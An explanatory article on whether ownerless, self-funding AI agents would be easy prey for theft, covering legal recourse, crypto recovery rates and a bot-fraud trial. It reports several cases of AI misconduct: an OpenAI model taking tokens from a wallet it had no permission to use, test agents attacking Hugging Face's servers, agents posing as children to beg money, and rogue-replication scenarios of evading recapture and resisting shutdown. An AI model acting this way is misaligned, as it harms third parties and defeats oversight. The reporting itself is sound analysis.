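# Rogue AI agents as targets for theft and fraud

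## What is an ownerless AI agent, and why might it be easy to rob?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. It can browse websites, write and run code, send messages and, if it has access to funds, spend money. Nearly every agent in use today works for a person or company that pays for its computing, can switch it off and is responsible for the damage it does. An agent is ownerless if no person or organisation controls or is responsible for its money and computing. To keep running, it would have to pay for computing, model use and transaction fees with money it earned or already held.

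Such an agent would therefore hold something worth stealing, and it could not sue a thief, complain to a bank or call the police. Some people conclude that ownerless agents would be so easy to rob that predators (people or AI systems that take an agent's money by theft, fraud or non-delivery) would take their money faster than they could earn it through honest trade. If so, theft would keep such agents scarce even if nobody set out to suppress them. Otherwise, theft would be one more business expense for them, and any limit on their numbers would have another cause.

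### Rogue and ownerless

A rogue agent acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. An agent is ownerless if no one pays for it or is accountable for what it does. An agent can be one without being the other.

On June 26, 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. It needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network where developers try out programs for the Ethereum blockchain. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model failed to get free tokens and then spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value, but the model was still plainly rogue. It also plainly belonged to OpenAI, which ran it and later published an account of what it had done.

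An agent can also end up with nobody controlling it without having disobeyed anyone, simply because its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, imagines a man who dies after setting up an agent to trade for him. His family has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address to serve them to, and the agent keeps trading.

The most exact definition of a neighbouring idea comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. An agent is self-sovereign, on their account, if it has four properties:

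- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without a human overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can acquire, manage and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as its surroundings change.

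Qu and colleagues arrange these on a ladder. A Level 1 agent uses tools but depends on a sponsor's accounts. At Level 2 it controls its own funds and breaks even, which they express as an inequality over some period such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers + transaction fees + failed and repeated work

At Level 3, the agent also copies itself, and new copies start up faster than anyone can take the old ones down. At Level 4, it can also rewrite its own strategies and code. The inequality has no term for theft. The claim that ownerless agents are easy to rob effectively adds theft as a sixth cost on the right-hand side and assumes it is large enough to reverse the inequality.

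"Ownerless" is a looser term than "self-sovereign". An agent that rents a single server and whose owner has vanished is ownerless, even though the hosting company could shut it down by closing the account, because the company doesn't own the agent's money. An agent that covers its own costs can still have an owner. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for the money of an agent that copies itself: each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies share one with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. The earliest self-funding agents will therefore probably have a person behind them who loses money in a theft and can go to the police.

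### How an agent could lose its owner

The oldest worry is that AI agents will escape human control. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described a scenario of "rogue replication", in which agents outside human control acquire resources and multiply. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, reports that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden clusters of these agents. METR still gave the threat lower priority in its testing than general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

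*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, splits autonomous replication into four parts. An agent must get hold of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install them on new machines, obtain money or computing power, and keep its access while evading recapture. The models tested could do many of the subtasks but not the whole process. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the scores are more out of date than the four-part breakdown.

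Escape may also take less than AISI's list suggests. Qu and colleagues note that some sellers of model access accept cryptocurrency. An agent that paid for each call would not have to copy any weights. It would need to move only its program, memory and keys to a server it rented, though it would then depend on the seller continuing to serve it. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* summarises a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that gives some reasons an agent might leave. Someone might instruct the agent to survive, or give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends. The agent might also work out that staying in operation is the best way to get its job done.

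Other agents would not need to escape, because someone would release them deliberately. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach" and compare it to the early days of Bitcoin, which its creator released for others to run. The newsletter *Hyperdimensional* describes its writer's meetings with people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe. In a scenario by Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, people who send agents out on missions typically give them some cryptocurrency to get started. A newly released agent would then have a balance worth stealing before it had earned anything.

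An AI agent can become ownerless through simple neglect. Hu and Fangting call an agent "feralized", a term borrowed from domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild, when its owner dies, loses the keys needed to reach it, or is a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that runs its affairs by votes on a blockchain) whose members no longer take part. Nobody monitors or corrects the agent any more, and over time it keeps whatever behaviour happens to cover its running costs. On the blockchain infrastructure that Hu and Fangting describe, the agent freezes when its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction and resumes if anyone tops the wallet up, even decades later. A thief who emptied the wallet would therefore stop the agent without destroying it. Their paper is design fiction built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, so it shows that feralization is conceivable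 but not how often it would happen.

### Wallets, keys and transfers that nobody can undo

An ownerless agent would need a way to hold money without proving who it is, which banks do not offer. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small company that an AI runs in public on a $100 budget. A human still had to open the accounts first, since these are "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". In AISI's tests, models handled cryptocurrency transactions well but failed completely when they tried to pass an identity check with a fabricated ID and a matching selfie. AISI expected better image generation to change that result, so the forgery problem may be temporary, but the legal one would remain.

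A cryptocurrency wallet avoids the problem. It consists of software and a secret key, and the money is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can create an address on the ledger without registering. To make a payment, the software writes a transfer and signs it with the key. The computers on the network add the transfer to the ledger if the signature matches the address and the balance is sufficient, but they do not check who signed it. Anyone who has the key can therefore spend the money. Many wallets generate their keys from a short list of words called a recovery phrase, so anyone who learns the words can rebuild the keys.

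The OpenAI model got its tokens by writing a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases. It checked 362 addresses and found one that held enough, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes part of the model's reasoning: "Private key public, funds could be stolen anytime." The model also judged the money "effectively abandoned". The network processed the payment as it would have processed one from the account holder. An AI system looking for money and taking a holding that seemed unguarded is close to what the easy-prey argument predicts, but this is a weak example because the tokens were worthless and the key was public.

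*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, lists irreversibility among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI. The ledger has no operator who can cancel a payment, so a victim normally gets money back only if the recipient chooses to return it. Exceptions take extraordinary measures. Hu and Fangting recall that halting one rogue program on Ethereum in 2016 required a contested change to the entire network's rules.

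An agent billed in dollars would also need money that holds its value against the dollar, so it would use stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and ties to an ordinary currency. Agents with owners already use them. At an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, agents spent more than $1,000 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on coffee, merchandise and payments to one another, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). The organisers had funded the wallets. Using stablecoins means relying on a company again, because the issuer can freeze tokens and might freeze a thief's or the agent's own.

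Hardware can partly protect the key. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can generate the key and store it where nobody can extract it, not even whoever deployed the agent. This guards against someone copying the key, but a fraudster could still persuade the agent to sign a bad payment.

### The argument, premise by premise

Ånestrand's scenario gives an early example of such a robbery. A cloud provider notices several accounts that buy large amounts of computing with cryptocurrency and run unusually heavy workloads, and guesses that the customer is a capable AI. Reporting this would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the model's weights and sells access to them on the dark web. The AI's payment method and workloads exposed it, and it has nobody to complain to about the theft.

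Applied to money, the argument has four premises:

1. An ownerless agent has no recourse, meaning no way to get its money back or have the taker punished.
2. Predators can recognise it and tell it apart from agents and people who do have recourse.
3. Predators will therefore prefer it to other victims.
4. What they take will exceed its honest surplus, which is what it earns by lawful trade or work, less its running cost.

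If all four hold, the typical ownerless agent loses money until it cannot pay for computing, and stops. The inference that most needs evidence is that these agents will run out of money because thieves prefer to target them. Burglars may well prefer houses without alarms, but most of those houses are not burgled in a given year.

An ownerless agent would have some recourse after a theft if somebody were able and willing to act for it. A stablecoin issuer might freeze the stolen tokens. A front, meaning a person or company that holds accounts or signs contracts on an agent's behalf, might complain in its own name. Other traders might refuse to deal with a known thief. Even without such help, an ownerless agent is only a little worse off than people whose cryptocurrency is stolen if they seldom recover it either.

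Thieves can't recognize an ownerless agent if its wallet looks like everyone else's. Hu and Fangting point out that nothing on the blockchain marks an owner's death, and that payments continue afterward. An agent that seems to have no one protecting it might also be a researcher's trap. The argument that ownerless agents are easy to rob doesn't account for this risk. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that in the summer of 2026 the security firm Symantec set up a decoy AI system, and a malicious agent disclosed its entire instruction set while attacking it.

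The agent that Symantec caught, which the firm named Skynet, also casts doubt on the idea that predators would single out ownerless agents. Its human operators built it to search the internet for exposed AI systems, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency at the victims' expense, so that each break-in could fund the next. This method works whether or not the target has an owner. If predators attack whatever is exposed, they have no preference for ownerless agents, which would make the third premise false, but a badly defended agent would still be robbed along with the rest. Predators might also have no preference for ownerless agents if those agents hold too little money. Each attempt costs a predator something, so an agent is a poor target, however helpless, if its balance is too small for the expected take to cover that cost.

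Whether an agent loses more to theft than it clears from honest work depends on how much it clears and how often it is robbed. A hypothetical agent that clears $50 a month and keeps $200 in its wallet would come out ahead if a thief emptied the wallet once a year, an average loss of about $17 a month, but not if this happened every quarter, an average loss of about $67 a month. These averages somewhat understate the danger, because an agent with an empty wallet cannot pay its next bill. *Hyperdimensional* suggests that competition among agents would probably push the price of online gig work down to subsistence. Agents would then clear almost nothing, and even rare thefts could bankrupt them. However, an agent that spreads its copies over separate wallets does not lose everything at once. In Ånestrand's scenario, theft has the opposite effect from the one the argument predicts, because buyers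 run the stolen model and the number of rogue AIs rises from about 100,000 to about 1 million.

### Does one exist yet?

The best-known rogue agents of 2026 had an owner, OpenAI. In July the company ran a large test of their hacking skills. It placed each agent in a supposedly isolated environment and told it to exploit a planted software flaw and submit a secret string as proof. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), which draws on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were faulty and that OpenAI had trained the models never to give up. The agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and 688 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an outside technology company.

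Of the four properties of self-sovereignty, these agents do well on operational independence and adaptation but fail on resources and persistence. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* observes that they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing, and that somebody else paid for every machine they used. A thief would therefore have found nothing to take. As *Hyperdimensional* explains, the agents also never copied their weights, which stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, where someone could have shut the agents down as a last resort. After Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, they carried on against OpenAI's own systems until July 19, when OpenAI began shutting the runs down.

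A hobby experiment in late 2026 came closer to an ownerless agent. A developer left Google's Gemini 4 Neon model on an isolated virtual machine with a letter saying that its owner had died. According to Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền*, the model found an empty account, a credit card that no longer worked and subscriptions about to lapse. It opened a wallet on the Solana blockchain, put more than forty sub-agents to work on online contests and won two prizes of 3 USDC each, which left it with about $5.52. Other leading models declined to carry on independently in the same situation. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* rightly treats the story as the developer's own claim. The owner was alive, the model ran on accounts he had set up, some of its backups failed when a cloud bill went unpaid, and he eventually stopped it. The $5.52 balance also does not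 show that the model covered its running costs.

Agents that publicly seek money also tend to have someone behind them. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that emailed people asking for $20 and said they faced shutdown without it, some of them posing as children. For *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) hired an agent from iLands, a platform where agents run independently and take commissions to pay for their model use. The developers of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, claimed to have built an AI that could fund itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. The CNAS report notes that agents' abilities were still limited at that point.

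News reports through November 2026 contain no confirmed case of an AI agent that supports itself financially without an owner. Ånestrand's scenario, published in May 2025, had about 100,000 rogue AIs operating by then, most of them earning money. That forecast looks badly wrong, but whatever has held such agents back may not last. ITWeb argues that each ingredient of self-sovereignty is already for sale, and the CNAS report, as quoted in *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), states that "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." The lack of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an ownerless agent would have no reason to announce itself, nor would a thief have any reason to report emptying its wallet.

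## Which protections would an ownerless agent lack?

People who steal cryptocurrency usually keep it, whoever the victim is, so an ownerless agent loses less than one might expect by having no recourse. It is worse off than a human victim by the money the human would have recovered, plus whatever protection the human gets from thieves' fear of punishment. A human can seek help from a court, from the exchange where the money ends up, from the company that runs a hijacked account, and under rules that make a bank or an insurer bear the loss. An ownerless agent can use almost none of these remedies in its own name, but some of them do very little for human victims either.

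### Courts

A court can order a thief to repay a victim, and can order an exchange to name the customer behind an account and hold that customer's money until the case ends. Only a legal person, such as a human or a company, can ask for these orders, and software is not a legal person. Judges have been unwilling to extend the category. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a US appeals court held that a macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself, because Congress had not given animals the right to sue under the copyright statute. A court would probably reject an agent's claim on similar grounds.

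Some US states have passed laws denying personhood to artificial intelligence, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's statute forbids public bodies from granting or recognising the legal personhood of AI, animals, plants and bodies of water.

A lawsuit is of little use against an anonymous thief, because the claimant needs a named defendant who is within the court's reach and still has the money. Small-claims courts are cheap, but a person who lost $200 from a wallet would still have to know whom to sue. The right to sue matters more in ordinary business. A customer who refuses to pay for finished work, or a supplier who takes payment and delivers nothing, often has a name and an address, and many of them will settle if the other side can credibly threaten a claim. An ownerless agent cannot make that threat, so it is more exposed to non-delivery than a human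 trader is.

### Exchanges and stablecoin issuers

A cryptocurrency exchange holds its customers' balances on its own books and converts them into ordinary money. Its staff cannot reverse a transfer on a blockchain, but they can lock an account that has received stolen coins. Many thieves eventually need an exchange to spend what they took, so exchanges are a good place to catch them.

Anti-money-laundering rules in most large economies require exchanges to verify their customers' identities, and exchanges' terms of service generally allow only people and registered companies. An ownerless agent therefore has no account from which to open a dispute. It could still send the exchange the transaction record and ask staff to freeze the thief's account. A human who keeps their own keys is in much the same position but can include a police report. Exchanges are often reluctant to hold a customer's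 money for long without an official request.

Stablecoin issuers have more power than exchanges. The program that runs a coin such as USDC includes a list of blocked addresses, and an address on that list can neither send nor receive the coin. The issuer can add a thief's address no matter where the thief lives. To repay the victim, the issuer must also cancel the frozen coins and issue replacements, or the authorities must win a court order over them. A thief can avoid the freeze by quickly swapping the coins for ether, which no company can freeze.

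An agent that asked a stablecoin issuer for help would also draw attention to its own wallet. Hu and Fangting discuss containing ownerless agents by freezing their funds, delisting them from websites and refusing them data services. They call this "quarantine rather than culling", since nobody can delete a program from a blockchain. If an issuer froze coins by mistake, a human owner could show identification and go to court, but an ownerless agent could do neither. The power to freeze may therefore be more of a danger than a protection for an agent that depends on stablecoins.

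### Account recovery

People who forget a password or have an account hijacked can usually get back in by proving who they are, with an identity document, a phone number or the card that pays the bills. This rarely recovers stolen money, but it prevents further losses. An ownerless agent has no identity to prove, and the models AISI tested could not fake one.

An agent that controls its own wallet is no worse off than a person who does, because nobody can reset the key for either of them if the recovery phrase is lost. The agent's weak point is its account with its hosting company or model provider. If the wallet key is on a rented server, a hijacker who takes over the hosting account may get the money, the agent's memory and the machine it runs on all at once. A human customer could call the company and have the hijacker removed, but an ownerless agent would lack this protection. For an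 agent with all its property in one account, being able to recover the account may matter more than the right to sue.

### Deposit insurance and refunds

Deposit insurance repays customers when a bank fails. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank, for each category of account ownership. It does not cover theft or cryptocurrency, so it would not help a human either if a thief emptied their wallet.

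Refunds for unauthorised payments are a valuable protection that an ownerless agent would lack. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who reports a stolen card or access code within two business days bears at most $50 of the loss. Reporting later raises the limit to $500, and the consumer can lose more only if they leave unauthorised transfers unreported for over 60 days after the transfers appear on a statement. The bank pays the rest. The Act defines a consumer as a natural person, which excludes companies as well as AI agents. British banks must also repay most people tricked by fraudsters into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim.

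Neither scheme covers cryptocurrency that a person sends from a wallet they control. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to apply the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to some stablecoin payments, but withdrew the proposal that May. An ownerless agent therefore has much less protection than a bank customer, but hardly less than a person who holds their own cryptocurrency. Because banks pay for unauthorised transfers, they also have a reason to spend money on detecting them, whereas no company has that reason to monitor a private wallet.

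### How much do victims of crypto fraud get back?

Americans reported $11.366 billion in cryptocurrency losses in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by Tom's Hardware. The total covers scams against individuals but not thefts from trading platforms. An FBI team that tries to stop payments soon after victims report them handled 3,900 incidents and froze more than $678 million. The team works with financial institutions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* describes cases in which it reversed wire transfers and returned the funds. So much of the frozen money was probably in banks. Even if all of it had been cryptocurrency, it would equal only about 6 per cent of the reported crypto losses.

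Prosecutors also seize cryptocurrency directly. At a White House event in October 2026, officials displayed a total of $938 million in restrained cryptocurrency, which authorities have blocked anyone from moving. IBTimes UK's *Trump Plans Crypto-Scam Crackdown Event* (2026) notes that nobody had said how much of this had reached victims. Together, the $938 million and the $678 million equal about 14 per cent of the 2025 losses. This is a generous estimate of recovery through these two channels, because it treats bank money as cryptocurrency and frozen money as repaid. The true share would be lower still because many victims never report their losses.

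Individual cases suggest recovery rates well below 14 per cent. IBTimes UK summarises an analysis by the legal publication Lawfare of 81 federal actions to seize assets linked to "pig butchering", a scam in which a fraudster befriends someone and steers them to a fake investment site. In one case, at least 13 victims lost more than $5 million and the government seized less than $80,000, or under 2 per cent. In another, the victims lost more than $14 million and the government recovered less than $650,000, or under 5 per cent. IBTimes UK may have chosen these two cases for the gap between losses and recoveries, so they do not show the average recovery rate. Victims appeared in court in only eight of the 81 cases, although they can also apply for a share of seized assets through a separate process called remission, which requires them to prove their losses and eligibility.

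Suppose a thief takes $200 from a wallet. A human victim would eventually recover $28 at the generous rate of 14 per cent, or $10 at 5 per cent. The victim of such a small theft would probably get nothing, because tracing and court proceedings cost far more than $200. Being unable to claim compensation therefore adds little to the agent's loss.

Theft victims who hope for compensation can lose more money to fraud. According to the security association ASIS International, the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about fraudsters who posed as lawyers or officials and offered to recover stolen cryptocurrency. The estimated losses were $1.4 billion, about twice what the FBI's team froze. An agent that knew it had no recourse would have less reason to believe such an offer, though a fraudster could still make one.

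Warnings may help potential victims more than repayment does. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people caught in cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them before they send more money. IBTimes UK reports that the FBI had notified 8,935 people by March 2026, and that officials estimated this had prevented more than $562 million in further losses. FOX 5 Atlanta reports that 78 per cent of the people notified in 2025 had not realised they were being scammed. No comparable service would contact an ownerless agent that kept paying a fraudster.

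### Punishment as a deterrent

Prosecution can protect people even when it repays nobody, by deterring or imprisoning thieves. The U.S. Department of Justice lists punishment and deterrence alongside compensation among its reasons for seizing assets. In announcing one such seizure, the department wrote that its computer crime section had secured more than 180 convictions since 2020 and court orders to return over $350 million. More than a million Americans reported cybercrime to the FBI in 2025 alone. Other prosecutors also convict cybercriminals, so these numbers do not give a conviction rate, but the chance that any one theft leads to a conviction is evidently small. The penalty may still be severe enough to deter some people.

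The risk of arrest can deter thieves from robbing an ownerless agent even if the agent can't call the police. A thief who empties a hundred wallets, one of them ownerless, runs almost the same risk of arrest as a thief who empties only the other ninety-nine. The agent loses this protection if thieves can identify the wallets whose theft nobody will report and rob only those. Deterrence also depends on someone noticing the crime, and a human who owns the robbed program has a strong reason to pursue the thief.

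### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023 three traders lost about $25 million when two brothers outmanoeuvred their automated trading programs. Humans owned the programs, so the case gives some idea of how useful an owner's recourse is when software makes the losing trade.

The programs practised "sandwich trading" on Ethereum. A sandwich bot watches for someone else's large order, buys the same token just ahead of it, and sells once the order has pushed up the price. Ethereum records transactions in batches called blocks, which computers called validators take turns proposing. A validator can get a ready-made block from an intermediary called a relay, which hides the contents until the validator has signed the header, a summary of the block.

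Anton and James Peraire-Bueno set up more than a dozen validators, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) recounts that the brothers placed eight bait transactions when one of these validators was about to propose a block. The bots responded by buying thinly traded tokens to resell at a profit. The relay offered the validator a block containing the bots' orders, and the validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the block's contents. The brothers then built their own block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. This left the bots with tokens they could not easily sell. The validator lost about 1 ether as a penalty under Ethereum's rules.

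Yakira, one of the bots' owners, testified that he woke to learn that all the wallets had been emptied. *In Trial for Taking $25M from Eth Sandwich Bots Yakira on Loss* (Lee, 2025) reports that he wrote to the brothers' wallet and threatened to go to Coinbase, a large exchange, or to the law. An ownerless agent could send the same message, but it could not credibly threaten legal action. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers refused requests to return the money (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*). Another witness, Chen, said that the proceeds were cashed out through Coinbase, partly to pay taxes (Inner City Press, 2025).

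Local police do not seem to have helped the owners much. One of the robbed firms was an Israeli company, Savannah Technologies (Bishop, 2025, *MIT Bros Go After 'Sandwichers' In $25M Crypto Heist Trial*). Lee reports that Yakira understood that Israeli police had closed their investigation, and US prosecutors asked the judge to bar questions about it. But American investigators traced the money and arrested both brothers in May 2024, about thirteen months after the trades. The charges were wire fraud and conspiracies to commit wire fraud, to launder money and to receive stolen property.

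A trial of almost four weeks ended in a hung jury in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that wire fraud requires a materially false statement and that Clarke found none. The bait transactions did not promise the traders a place in any particular block. A validator's signature was not a promise to publish a valid block, since the validator could accept the penalty instead. Ethereum had no terms of use that bound the brothers. Clarke relied on a 2025 ruling in which another judge in the same court set aside Avraham Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction over more than $100 million taken from the trading platform Mango Markets.

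Prosecutors have appealed the Eisenberg ruling, DL News reports, but they probably cannot appeal Clarke's decision. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government may not appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a deadlocked jury. UA.News reports that Clarke's decision closes the case, so the owners will get no repayment through it, and neither Steptoe nor Protos' *Code is Law* mentions repayment by other means. The owners could in principle bring a civil suit, which has a lower standard of proof, but more than three years have passed and time limits may bar some claims.

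Because the bots had human owners, the brothers were arrested, tried and kept under criminal charges for two and a half years, but the owners apparently received no money. The prosecution has some deterrent value, though investigators would hardly have made the same effort over a $200 wallet. The owners also testified to the jury that they would not have let their bots make the trades if they had known what would follow. An ownerless agent would have nobody to say this on its behalf.

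The acquittal does not make it lawful to defraud bots. Clarke's reasoning rested on the lack of a false statement, not on the victims' use of software to trade. A seller who takes an agent's payment for goods he never intends to send has lied, and a marketplace with binding terms of use might also lead to a different result. According to Protos, Clarke left open whether the brothers' conduct "violated uncharged crimes".

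### Is it a crime to empty an ownerless wallet?

Theft generally means taking property that belongs to someone else, so emptying a wallet that belonged to nobody might not be theft. But most wallets that look ownerless would still have a legal owner. When a person dies, their property passes to their heirs, even if the heirs don't know about it or can't reach it. Someone who loses a key still owns the coins. If a rogue agent stole its money, the original victims still have a claim to it, and taking it from the agent would still be theft.

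Under US law, property becomes ownerless when its owner abandons it, which requires giving it up and intending not to reclaim it. An owner's silence does not prove that intention. The OpenAI model that treated its test tokens as abandoned had no evidence that anyone had renounced them. The clearest example would be a developer who releases an agent, gives it money and publicly disclaims ownership of both. No court has decided whether such a statement would be enough, or who would own what the agent earned afterwards.

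If nobody owned a rogue agent's money, one possible rule is the old common-law principle that a wild animal belongs to whoever captures it. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court awarded a fox to the man who killed and took it, not the man who had been chasing it. Hu and Fangting suggest that the same rule could lead to bounty markets, in which anyone who takes control of an ownerless agent becomes its owner. Seizing the agent would then be lawful. But an agent is more like a stray dog than a fox, because someone made it and put it to work, and stray domestic animals traditionally still belong to their owners. Hu and Fangting observe that the law settles the cases in between by decree, protecting mustangs as heritage and treating feral pigs as pests.

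The money might also belong to the state. In England, ownerless property generally goes to the Crown under the doctrine of *bona vacantia*, and American states take custody of unclaimed property after a period of inactivity. Taking the money could then be theft from the public. The state can collect the balance of a forgotten bank account because the bank can hand it over. But if a wallet's only key is inside an agent, no one can hand over the money, so the state could not collect on its claim. No court has yet had to decide whether a captor, a former owner or the state owns the money in an AI agent's wallet.

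Someone who takes a rogue agent's money might commit a crime even if the money belongs to nobody, because the agent has to run on a computer that belongs to someone. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A wallet key is information, so breaking into a rented server to copy one would probably violate this law regardless of who owned the wallet. The hosting company could report the break-in, and could sue in its own name if its losses reached $5,000 in a year.

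Prompt injection, in which a predator plants text that the agent treats as an instruction, is a harder case. The predator might just email an address that the agent had made public, without getting past any password, and it is unsettled whether that counts as unauthorised access to the server. A predator who worked out a wallet's key from a publicly known recovery phrase might never touch the server.

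Fraud law might cover some of these cases, depending on the country. US wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain property by false statements. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that, under the closely related mail fraud statute, what is obtained must be property in the hands of a victim. A defendant could argue that an ownerless agent is not a victim and holds no property. That argument has less room under the English Fraud Act 2006, which covers false statements submitted to a machine, with or without a human involved, and requires only that the liar act dishonestly and intend to gain money or cause a loss. As the Act is worded, a person could commit fraud by lying to an ownerless agent for money. No court has ruled on such a case.

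### Should AI systems have private-law rights?

Legislators could settle many of these questions by letting AI systems own property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should have this right, along with the rights to make contracts and to sue people who harm them. Corporations already have such rights. Salib and Goldstein mainly want to prevent violent conflict between humans and advanced AI, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

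They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Under present law, a company can switch off or reprogram an AI system whose goals differ from its own. It has good reason to, because a system whose goals overlap 40 per cent with the company's is worth much less to it than a replacement with an 80 per cent overlap. The AI system can foresee this and so has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to strike early. Threats of punishment do little to deter the system, because it already expects to be shut down.

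Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would not reliably solve the problem, because it helps the AI system only at humans' expense, and humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable. Contracts, by contrast, benefit both sides. Humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer drug, for example, and a court could enforce each deal. After many such deals, the value of future trade would exceed what either side could win by attacking. AI systems would also need property rights, because contracts would be worthless to a party that could not keep what it earned. Similarly, an agent that regularly loses its earnings to unpunished theft gains little from trading peacefully.

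The main objection is that the argument works only while humans have something to sell. If AI systems become better than people at everything, they may no longer need to trade with people, and by then property rights will have helped them grow rich. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic principle of comparative advantage. An AI system may do the bookkeeping faster than any person, but if its time is worth much more in drug research, it gains by paying a person to keep the books. Trade can therefore remain worthwhile for both sides for longer than many people expect, but this does not guarantee that the human's wage will be enough to live on, or that a powerful AI system will gain more by trading with people than by seizing what they own.

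Salib and Goldstein's safety argument concerns systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It is much weaker for an agent that earns a few dollars from online contests and threatens nobody. Rights would also be of little use to an agent in hiding. To sue a thief, it would have to appear before a court that could order it shut down, so the agent might prefer to accept the loss.

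### A company with no human members

An agent might get legal protection without any new rights if a company held its money. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has proposed doing this with a limited liability company, a common American business form whose owners are called members. A human sets up the company as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides. The human then withdraws. The company is still a legal person that can own a wallet, sign contracts and sue, and the program makes all its decisions.

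Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that some statutes let the operating agreement override this rule. He also suggests setting up two companies that own each other, so that each always has a member. No court has tested either arrangement, and other legal scholars doubt that judges would accept them, because legislators plainly did not mean to create companies without people.

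State laws against AI personhood may not prevent an AI system from acting through a company. Utah's statute forbids public bodies to recognise an AI system as a person, but a company that follows an AI system's decisions is still a company, which Utah already recognises as a person. A court might still see the arrangement as a way around the ban. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address the gap more directly by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

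If the arrangement held up, taking money from the agent's wallet would be theft from a legal person, and the company could hire a lawyer to pursue the thief. The company would still struggle to open a bank account, because US banks must normally identify at least one human who controls a company customer. It would also need to pay yearly fees and keep an address for receiving legal papers. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent getting past similar requirements by hiring people to pose as its owner, which would put the agent at the mercy of those people.

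## Can a thief tell that a trader is an ownerless agent?

A thief that wanted to rob only ownerless agents would have to establish that a trader is automated, that it runs on a language model, and that nobody owns it. Researchers have built fairly accurate tests for automation and very accurate ones for identifying the model, but none of these tests shows whether an agent has an owner.

### Is the trader automated?

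On a public blockchain, a thief can read every transaction an address has made. People stop trading to sleep and tend to favour round numbers, while a program can trade at any hour and in any amount. Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, turned habits like these into 83 measurements per address. One was the longest pause in each two-day period, which for a human should include a night's sleep. Their best classifier was right 83 per cent of the time on 133 human and 137 bot addresses. It relied mainly on the timing and frequency of outgoing transactions and on their fee settings. Two people had labelled the addresses by judgement and needed a third to settle 31 of the 270 cases, so some labels may be wrong.

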